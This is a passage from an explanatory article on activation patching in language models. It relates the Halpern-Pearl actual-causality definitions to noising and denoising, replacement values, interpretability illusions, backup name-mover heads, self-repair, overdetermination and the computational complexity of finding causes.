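denoising run: y(a(x′), h), where "Mary" wins

The contrast run is part (a) of AC2, and the denoising run is one of the runs that part (b) requires. Part (b) also requires "Mary" to win when any of the later components go back to their clean values, and the 2005 version adds the runs in which only some of the variables in W take contrast values. A successful denoising run is therefore partial evidence for a cause under the older definitions. This argument fails under the 2015 version, which does not let W take contrast values.

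### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit, in which components A and B feed a component C, to show how much the two methods can differ. Let A and B be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run.

| Run | A | B | C := A and B | C := A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A (or denoise B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise A (or noise B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
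| Contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND gate, noising either A or B changes C from 1 to 0, while denoising either one alone leaves C at 0. In the OR gate, noising either one alone leaves C at 1, while denoising either one restores it to 1. Patching C itself has an effect in every case.

Noising A and denoising B are the same computation, because both set A to 0 and B to 1. They differ only in the run whose outcome they explain. In the AND gate, this run shows that the clean success depended on A, and also that the contrast run's failure did not depend on B alone. Under the 2015 version, the verdicts are:

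| Gate | A = 1 in the clean run | A = 0 in the contrast run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | But-for cause of C = 1 | Part of a joint cause of C = 0 |
| OR | Part of a joint cause of C = 1 | But-for cause of C = 0 |

The pattern reverses because an AND gate fails if either A or B fails, so its failure has the structure of an OR gate. The forest fire that either the lightning or the match could start was an OR gate. Halpern also describes an AND version, in which the fire needs both, so each is a but-for cause.

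Real circuits also have components in series. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the contrast prompt is random words, denoising the head fails because "Peace" is still missing, while denoising the neuron succeeds because its clean activation reflects both words. But if the contrast prompt changes only "Nobel", denoising the head should also succeed. The head's activation is therefore a but-for cause of the failure on the second contrast prompt but not on the first, although the network and the clean prompt are the same.

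### The replacement value

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models read code, warns that patching results depend on the prompts, how the experimenter corrupts them, the size of the patched unit and the measure of behaviour. In a causal model, these are choices of replacement value, variable and event, and each can change the conclusion about what caused the behaviour.

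The replacement value matters most. AC2 is satisfied if some possible value of H removes the effect, and the numbers in an activation could in principle be any size. If an experimenter overwrites a head's activation with an enormous vector that favours "John", the rest of the running total becomes negligible and the model outputs "John". Overwriting almost any component could flip the output this way, so almost every activation would count as a cause.

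The usual remedy is to allow only natural values, which are those the component takes on some real prompt. This is consistent with Halpern's framework, in which a causal model lists each variable's possible values and the list is assumed to be finite. Zero and the mean are often not natural values. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with either one pushes a model too far from activations that could actually occur. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, a pair of values that they never take together.

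Even with natural values, the result of patching depends on which contrast prompt supplies them. Suppose the contrast prompt only swaps the order of the names, beginning "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The answer is still "Mary". If head 9.9 simply copies the recipient's name, its activation will be much the same on both prompts, and patching it will do almost nothing. If the contrast prompt instead has "Mary gave", patching the same head on the same clean prompt can make a large difference. Patching earlier heads that track whether the repeated name came first or second should have more of an effect when the names swap places.

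*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the contrast prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use two kinds of contrast prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. A component could be a cause of the model's answer relative to one kind but not the other, so it makes sense to state the replacement value as part of the causal claim. Without that value, the claim that the activation was a cause means only that some value in an unstated set would have changed the output, which becomes easier to satisfy as the set grows.

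### The event

Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 4 to 1, so "Mary" goes from about 55 times as probable as "John" to about 2.7 times. The original activation is then a but-for cause of the difference being above 2, but not of its being above 0. It therefore helps explain how much more probable "Mary" is than "John", but not why "Mary" is more probable.

At the extreme, the event could be that the difference is exactly 4. Any patch that changed the difference at all would then remove the event, so every component with any influence would be a but-for cause. Avoiding this requires a threshold. Mueller points out that researchers commonly measure continuous effects and then apply an arbitrary cut-off to decide which components belong in a circuit, which turns their results into yes-or-no claims.

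Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for exploration because thresholds can mislead. A component that contributes a lot can look irrelevant if it doesn't move the output past the threshold, and one contributor among many can look decisive if it happens to do so. This advice is right for finding components, but a change in a continuous measure shows only token influence. Showing token causation also requires an event, and so a threshold to define it.

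The logit difference also leaves out information. It falls whether the score of "Mary" falls or the score of "John" rises, and a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can shrink it by pulling all the scores together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two words' scores separately. The logit difference can also stay the same while the model's top word changes, for example if a patch raises the score of "the" above both names.

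### The grain of the variables

An experimenter can patch a layer's whole output, one attention head, one neuron, or one direction in the space of activations. Patching a direction changes one weighted sum of the neurons' activations and leaves the components at right angles to that direction unchanged. These are different variables, so a causal conclusion about one does not automatically apply to another.

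Under AC3, the minimality condition, whether an MLP block counts as a cause can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose that changing a single neuron in the block flips the output. If the causal model has one variable for the whole block, the block's activation is a cause. If it has a variable for each neuron, the full set of neurons in the block is not a cause, because changing a smaller part of the set is enough to flip the output.

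Patching a coarse variable can also work when patching finer ones fails. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used distributed alignment search to look in GPT-2 small for the information about which name came first. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. Patching along one direction in the running total after layer 8 gave the intended answer on about 70% of prompts. When they searched each head in that layer separately, the figure was about 0%. So on almost every prompt, no single head's best direction was a but-for cause of the choice of name, but a direction in the running total, to which the heads contribute, often was.

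### Dormant pathways

Patching a direction can also change the output through a part of the network that did nothing in the original run. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network copies a number x to its output using three hidden units:

H1 := x

H2 := 0

H3 := x

output := 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3

The input x affects the output only through H3. H1 carries x, but the output doesn't depend on H1. H2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. If x is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and if x is 5, they are (5, 0, 5).

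Patching from the second run into the first along the direction that weights H1 and H2 equally changes the sum H1 + H2 from 1 to 5 and leaves H3 and the difference H1 − H2 unchanged. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The same thing would happen if the network stored x along this direction. But patching H1 alone doesn't change the output, and neither does patching H2 alone, since H2 is 0 in both runs. Patching along the direction changes the output because it turns part of the difference in H1 between the runs into a change in H2.

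This is a case of recoding variables, like Hall's example of the pollster. Write S for H1 + H2 and D for H1 − H2. The output equation becomes:

output := S − D + H3

In a model with these variables, S = 1 is a but-for cause of the output being below 3. The replacement value, S = 5, occurs naturally whenever x is 5, but S and D never differ naturally. Restricting each variable to natural values therefore doesn't prevent the problem. An experimenter also can't simply forbid unnatural combinations, since every noising patch combines one activation from one prompt with the rest from another.

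Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They tried to make the model output the wrong name by patching between prompts that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. They trained one direction on the activations inside the MLP block of layer 8 and another on the running total after that layer. They split each direction into a part that the relevant later weights read and a part that they don't. They report how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it reversed the ranking of the two names. On the first measure, zero means the patch had no effect, and more than 100% generally means that the wrong name leads.

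| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the right name's lead, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. This makes sense if the direction combines a part that differs between the prompts but has no effect with a part that has an effect but hardly differs. Replacing the whole activation sets the second part to its value from the other prompt, which is nearly the same. But in the running total, all the patches had similar effects, and Makelov and colleagues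 treat the direction there as genuine. They recommend patching the running total because it is a bottleneck, with no parallel route around it.

They also trained directions in GPT-2 XL separately for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along these directions could change the model's answer from one fact to the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the later weights ignore, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

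Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that the cases it describes are discoveries about distributed representations, since natural variation in activations will generally extend into directions that later weights ignore. To show that the test for illusions is too strict, they apply it to H3 in the toy network, which is uncontroversially the right variable. The part of the H3 direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5, so H3 fails the test.

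This argument is weaker than it looks, because the patching formula requires a unit vector and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is not one. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the mismatch larger, but the mismatch actually shrinks. The suspicious direction through H1 and H2 also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, the test cannot tell the good direction from the bad one, so the toy network cannot show whether the test is too strict.

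Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The trained MLP direction reversed the ranking on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference while making only a trivial change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference. In the experiments on facts, a direction trained and tested on the same pair is overfitted and would be unlikely to work for other facts.

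That last objection applies directly to claims about a single prompt. Training a direction to flip one output resembles choosing a replacement value from an unlimited range, so success shows little. The dispute over the word "illusion" matters less, because both sides accept that the patch has a real effect. The patch shows that the output depends on the chosen variable, but not that the network used that pathway to reach its answer in the unpatched run.

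It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs and affect the output only under an intervention. It treats some departures from natural activations as harmless and others as "pernicious". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted silent pathways in models so that the researchers would know which interventions relied on them. When the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on a gender task came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring about single units, but the measure could miss a pathway that a patch activates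 by slightly changing thousands of neurons.

### Sampled outputs

Everything so far assumes that the prompt fixes the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, treating a network's activations and output as deterministic for a fixed input and intervention. This is true of the logits, and of the output under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring word. Chatbots usually sample instead, picking words at random according to their probabilities, so the random draw is also part of the context.

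Suppose a model outputs "Mary" with probability 60% and "John" with probability 40%, and a patch makes the two equally likely. The unpatched model samples "Mary", and we want to know whether it would have sampled "John" with the patch. Running the patched model again gives "John" half the time, but this mixes the effect of the patch with chance, since a new run without the patch would give "John" 40% of the time. The random draw therefore has to stay the same. The draw can be represented as a random number between 0 and 1 that gives "Mary" if it is below 0.6 without the patch, or below 0.5 with it. Since the model sampled "Mary", the number was below 0.6. The patch changes the output only if the number was between 0.5 and 0.6, which has a probability of one in six.

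An experimenter who recorded the random draw can replace this probability with a definite answer. For text whose draw was not recorded, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes that sampling adds random noise to every word's score and picks the highest total. It infers noise consistent with the observed text, then reuses that noise in the altered model. With more than two possible words, the result depends on this assumption about sampling, because other procedures can give each word the same probability but respond differently to a patch. An experimenter who only wants to explain the model's preference can avoid the problem by choosing an event defined by the logits.

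### Can anyone know what would have happened?

Researchers disagree about whether claims like these can be established at all. Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs. For head 9.9, the first concerns whether its activation is associated with the output. The second concerns what happens to the output when someone changes the activation. The third concerns whether the output on this particular run would have been different if the activation had been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not in general support a claim on a higher one.

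In most sciences the third rung is out of reach of direct experiment. A doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot also observe the same patient at the same time without it. Pearl's method for such cases has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the outside factors from what actually happened.
2. Action: change the variable in question.
3. Prediction: use the equations to work out the result, keeping the outside factors as inferred.

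Mueller argues that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers control the whole computation and can read every value in it. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, by which they mean data with known variation in the thing under study.

Joshi and colleagues apply their view to raw activations as well as to concepts such as sentiment or honesty, so it conflicts with Mueller's even if Mueller means only edits to raw activations. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". According to them, patching performs only the action step and lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps.

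Under greedy decoding, a patched run seems to answer the third-rung, or counterfactual, question about its prompt exactly. The only outside factor is the prompt, which the experimenter already knows, so abduction is trivial. Prediction is a forward pass through the unchanged later layers, whose equations are the structural model. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* describes interventions as concerning populations and counterfactuals as concerning individuals, but this distinction no longer matters once the prompt is fixed, because the population then has one member with one possible outcome.

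*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) already relies on this, using the results of patches on given inputs as the correct answers when training models to predict whether a patch will change an output, and to what. In discussing refusals, Joshi and colleagues also allow that a third-rung result can support the claim that, on one forward pass, an intervention would have caused the model to refuse. They leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual. The two always coincide for a fixed prompt and a deterministic output, but they can differ when the output is sampled, as the gap between one in two and one in six shows.

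Their doubts are much better founded for concepts. Suppose someone asks whether a model would have recommended a restaurant if it had represented the review as negative. No activation is labelled "the same review, but negative". An experimenter could copy an activation from a negative review, but that review might also be about different food or have a different length. Training a method to separate sentiment from topic helps only if the data contain cases where one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues give this as a reason for supervision, since the learned variables need not correspond to sentiment or topic separately if the two always vary together.

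In such a case, the experimenter knows for certain what the edited network does, but not whether the edit changed only sentiment, and rerunning the same patch cannot resolve that. The toy network has the same problem. Patching the sum H1 + H2 makes the output 5, but this does not show that the network stores x in that sum.

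## Why can removing a real cause leave the output unchanged?

A patch that leaves the output unchanged does not show that the component was idle. Suzy's throw shattered the bottle even though Billy's rock would have shattered it anyway, and a network can contain a head in Billy's position. Suppose that a head N pushes the output towards "Mary" on the usual prompt, and that a later head B does the same only if N fails. With invented numbers, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is:

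Y := −1 + n + b

Here n and b are the contributions of heads N and B. N contributes 3. B contributes 0 while N works and 2.5 when an experimenter removes N.

| Run | n | b | Y | Higher-scoring name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 0 | 2 | Mary |
| N removed | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Mary |
| B removed | 3 | 0 | 2 | Mary |
| N removed, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | John |

Removing N lowers the logit difference only from 2 to 1.5, so "Mary" goes from about 7.4 to about 4.5 times as probable as "John". A researcher who ignored effects smaller than 1 would leave N out of the circuit. But N was responsible for the whole preference for "Mary" in the clean run, so this is a case of preemption.

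Removing B alone also changes nothing, but for a different reason. B contributed nothing in the clean run, so the null result is correct about that run, but it doesn't show that B is irrelevant to the network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to tell a dormant backup from a component that never matters. For example, suppose the invented network had a third head that always contributes 0. That head and B have the same activation in the clean run, and removing either has no effect. Once N is removed, removing B as well changes the output, but removing the third head still doesn't.

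### Holding the backup still

The last row of the table is the kind of test that the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition requires. The event is that "Mary" outranks "John" (Y > 0). The test puts B in the set W, holds it at its actual value of 0, and changes n from 3 to 0. Y becomes −1, so n = 3 is an actual cause. The witness is B held at 0 with n changed to 0. B has the same role as Billy's rock, which Halpern keeps from hitting the bottle.

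B's contribution of 0 is not a cause of the answer in the clean run, since raising it to 2.5 would only help "Mary". In the run without N, however, b = 2.5 is a but-for cause, because removing B as well takes Y from 1.5 to −1. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to hold the original component responsible for an output or the parts that compensate after its removal, and they suggest using actual causality to decide. Under the 2015 definition, which of them is responsible depends on which run we want to explain.

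Interpretability researchers already measure something close to this witness. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of a change as its effect when every later component responds normally. The direct effect is what remains when every other variable, apart from the output, keeps its value from the clean run. For removing N:

total effect = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5

direct effect = −1 − 2 = −3

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total change minus the direct change. In this example, self-repair is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5, which is the amount B adds.

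Wang and colleagues used a variant, path patching, to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits. Path patching changes a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. For routes from a head straight to the logits, they kept the other attention heads at their clean values but let the MLP blocks change in response. So W was the set of other attention heads, whereas for McGrath and colleagues' direct effect W is every other variable except the output.

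A component with a direct effect of zero may still have contributed to the output. In GPT-2 small, the heads that steer the name movers' attention lose most of their effect if an experimenter freezes the name movers. Halpern gives a small example in which A sets both B and C, and D is 1 if either of them is. A is a but-for cause of D, yet freezing B or C at 1 hides this because D then stays at 1 whatever A is. Halpern's 2015 definition still counts A as a cause because it requires only that D depend on A for some choice of W, the set of frozen variables, and here W can be empty. An experimenter who always freezes every other component tests only one choice of W and can miss causes like A.

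### Backups in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered real backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found, all at once, by replacing their activations with averages over sentences that had three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the altered network, they found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mainly copy the name of the person giving the drink.

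Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment and added the freezing step. Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers still removed, freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact network lowered the difference by another 0.57. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

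Suppose one prompt behaved exactly like these averages. Removing the name movers would leave the difference above 2, so they would not be a but-for cause of its being above 2. Removing them with the backups frozen would lower the difference to about 1.72, so under the 2015 definition they would be a cause of its being above 2, with the eight frozen heads as W. This witness would not show that they caused "Mary" to outrank "John", because 1.72 is still well above 0. Unlike B, the real backups contributed 0.57 before anything was removed.

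Backups account for only part of the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues had called "negative name movers" because they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Without the name movers' output, the backups attend more to the name and copy it, while the negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. The weaker suppression raises the score of "Mary" without any head replacing the name movers.

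### Self-repair in other networks

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt they ablated one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts, and measured how the later layers' direct effects on the top word changed. Removing an attention layer could cause a later attention layer to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top word's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and there they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

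Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 small has backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole layers, and ordinary text rather than narrow tasks. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head over a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's training data. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. A head's average rate of repair is therefore a poor guide to whether anything compensated for it on a particular prompt.

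Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before it computes the logits, a model divides the running total by a scale factor that grows with the total's size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the original factor and S′ the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that:

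change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

As an invented example, suppose the right word's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head matters most, though they treat this figure as rough.

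Rescaling can hide a head's effect when we measure how far a logit moved, but it can't explain why "Mary" stays ahead of "John". The final scale factor multiplies every logit equally, so apart from any constant bias it can't change which name has the higher logit. Rescaling also seems to be a minor part of the backup behaviour on the name task. When Gong and colleagues kept the scale factors at their clean values, the effect of ablating the backups still grew by about 80% as much as it did when the factors could change.

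Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, for why a network would compensate for damage that it never suffers in normal use. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a sign in the running total that the task is done, so later heads don't repeat it. In support, they report that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and that these heads start doing so on the name task if they receive the running total that the name movers normally read. On this view, "backup" describes what the heads do on these particular sentences. But the hypothesis doesn't fit induction heads, which continue repeated patterns and do not seem to have later heads that compensate for them.

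### Does freezing credit heads that achieve nothing?

A later component can also hide a head's removal by cancelling the head's contribution in the first place. McGrath and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a toy network in which an input u sets x, and the output is y = x + f. In each version, the rule for f makes the total effect of setting x to 0 exactly zero:

erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

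self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u

The same contrast is possible in the invented network if an eraser head E replaces B. E always contributes e = −n, and the logit difference is 1 + n + e.

| Run | With backup: −1 + n + b | With eraser: 1 + n + e |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1 + 3 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 |
| N removed | −1 + 0 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| N removed, later head frozen | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
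| Both heads removed | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

In both networks, removing N flips the answer only if the later head is frozen. Under the 2015 definition, N's contribution is therefore a cause of "Mary" in both. The network with the eraser has the same structure as the boulder and hiker example, since "Mary" leads by 1 with or without the pair.

If we rejected the frozen run because the network never enters that state, we would also have to reject the result for the network with the backup, in which N and B are never both inactive without intervention. A rule against unnatural states would discard the right verdict along with the wrong one, the same problem Rosenberg and Glymour found with using normality to explain Suzy's throw. Still, Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce combinations of activations that are impossible on any input, and that networks may then behave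 erratically. They suggest freezing the normalisation, or patching single paths, to limit how far an intervention takes a network from normal operation.

An experimenter can measure what the later head contributed in the clean run, which makes a better test possible. B contributed 0, so freezing it has the same effect as removing it. E contributed −3, so freezing it leaves that subtraction in place after the contribution it was cancelling is gone. Removing both heads, as in the last row of the table, tells the two networks apart. The test uses information that the 2015 definition leaves out, which is whether the frozen component was helping or hindering the output.

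This matters in practice because erasure is common. In the Chinchilla model, by layer 23 of 32, almost all the response to removing an attention layer came from MLP blocks erasing less. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the effect to small numbers of neurons. In one test on Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last block offset 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

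If an early component adds x to the correct word's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. This total effect equals the first component's net contribution, while its direct effect, x, overstates it. When a backup compensates for a removed head, the direct effect is the better guide because the total effect understates what the head did. Both happen on the name task, so neither effect alone measures the name movers' share of the output.

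### When two components act at once

Freezing does not help with overdetermination. Suppose two heads each contribute 3, so the logit difference is −1 + 3 + 3 = 5. Removing either one leaves 2, so the model still outputs "Mary". Freezing the other head changes nothing because it is already at its actual value. The answer changes only if we remove both heads, so they are a joint cause.

A continuous measure would still detect both heads, since removing either lowers the logit difference by 3. According to Mueller, simultaneous causes in networks may often be detectable because their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. This fails when a component's output has levelled off. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of two inputs, up to a maximum of 3. If each input is 3, removing either leaves the output at 3, so no measure of the output can detect the removal.

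Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but that simultaneous overdetermination "has not yet been attested in large language models". Later work has come closer to showing such overdetermination.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for OR gates in GPT-2 small by searching for circuits twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They worked with edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Noising one input of an OR gate leaves its output unchanged, so they classed an edge as part of an OR gate if only the denoising search found it. As expected, removing one such edge had little effect on the model's predictions. On the name task, the edges feeding an OR gate came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same functional group.

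This is decent evidence of overdetermination rather than preemption. A dormant backup contributes nothing useful in the clean run, so copying its clean activation into the contrast run should restore nothing, and the denoising search should miss it. However, the classification depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the evidence comes from a small model, GPT-2 small.

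Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested somewhat larger models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on two-step questions. One was about *The Lion King*, with "Simba" as the intermediate step and "Scar" as the answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions on which replacing all 12 activations had changed Qwen's preferred answer, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

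In these results, the patched run's answer is overdetermined, not the original answer. Call two such subsets P and Q. In the clean run, changing either is enough to lose "Scar", so "Scar" depends on both, as the output of an AND gate does. If an experimenter patches P and Q together, the model prefers "Simba", and it still does if either one is restored.

Yavuz also cites a finding that large language models have several different sparse circuits for one task, including one in which no single edge is indispensable. This is closer to what Mueller had in mind, but a circuit that repairs itself would have no indispensable edge either. To settle this, an experimenter would have to show that two components were both active in the clean run and that removing either one left the output unchanged.

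### Dependence is not transitive

Mueller's second problem is that dependence is not always transitive. The output can depend on a neuron M, and M on an earlier head A, without the output depending on A. Suppose M receives 2 from A and 2 from other heads, and the logit difference is M − 1.

| Run | M | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 3 |
| A removed | 2 | 1 |
| M set to 0 | 0 | −1 |

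M's value of 4 is a but-for cause of "Mary" winning, and A's contribution is a but-for cause of M being 4. But "Mary" still wins when A is removed. Holding M at 4 would only cut A off from the output, so A is not a cause of "Mary" winning under the 2015 definition either.

Mueller takes two conditions from Halpern's 2016 book. Together they guarantee that if M depends on A and the output depends on M, then the output depends on A. First, A must be able to produce every value that M can take. The example fails this condition because removing A only lowers M to 2. Second, every route from A to the output must pass through M. The network with the eraser fails this condition because N affects the output directly as well as through E. E's contribution depends on N, and it keeps the logit difference at 1 instead of 4, but the difference is still 1 when N is removed.

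Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most networks. Each later neuron receives input from many others, so a single one can seldom determine its value, and the number of routes between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The running total after a layer satisfies the second condition because everything passes through it, but it is hard to interpret as a whole.

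A search for components that affect the output can therefore miss the ones that explain how an intermediate step came about. Mueller demonstrates this with Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had traced a circuit that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Its parts were features, which are directions in the activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One feature, in the attention output of layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing fed into this feature in the published circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

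Mueller reran the method but measured effects on the succession feature's activation instead of on the final logit difference. In the new circuit, features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the next detect runs of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that detect increasing runs. A parallel chain begins with a feature for all commas and narrows to commas inside lists of numbers. The succession feature also turned out to respond mainly to numbers, not to ordered lists in general.

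The case covers one feature, and Mueller labelled the parts by hand. The earlier features are missing from the first circuit because the method drops any feature whose effect on the output falls below a threshold. The output may still have depended on them slightly, and they strongly affected a feature that the method kept.

Keeping every such local dependency would make circuits unreadable. Mueller's new circuit also included features for numbers inside bracketed citations, which probably reflect the format of the example texts more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect other components but not the output, and using more varied prompts to filter out those that matter only for one kind of text. Mueller also advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins. The arrows from the number detectors to the succession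 feature are evidence about what activated that feature. A separate experiment is needed to test whether the detectors caused the model to output "4".

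## How can the causes of one output be searched for?

In the invented network with heads N and B, an experimenter had to freeze B to see that N caused "Mary" to win. The choice of which head to freeze is obvious when there are only two, but in a real network nobody knows in advance what to freeze, so the experimenter has to search.

Suppose that a contrast prompt supplies one replacement value for each component. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, each component in a test can be set to its contrast value, frozen at its clean value, or left to respond to the others. Ten components give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and all of them could reveal a cause except the 1,024 that set no component to its contrast value. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations. With two replacement values for each component, ten components would give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

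Many of these combinations are redundant. Freezing a component only matters if it comes after a changed one, because earlier components keep their clean values anyway. To test head 9.9 by itself, we only need to consider freezing the 24 heads in the last two layers, which leaves 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations. For a head in the first layer, there are 132 later heads and about 5 × 10³⁹ combinations.

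### How hard the problem is

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. A "yes" answer to a problem in NP can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a witness, which one patched run can check, but finding the witness is slow. "Complete" means that a method that solved every case of this problem quickly could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

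The proof turns a logic problem into a question about causes. The problem is whether any assignment of values to the yes-or-no variables X₁ to Xₙ makes a given formula true. Halpern builds a causal model in which X₀ sets all the other X variables, and Y is 1 if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual context, every variable is 0. Changing X₀ to 1 changes the other X variables to 1, except those frozen at 0. Choosing which variables to freeze is therefore the same as choosing an assignment, so X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

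*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) explains why the earlier versions are harder. Even with a proposed witness, one must check part (b) of AC2 for every subset of the other variables. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP.

| Version | Is one variable's value a cause? | Is a set of values a cause? |
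|---|---|---|
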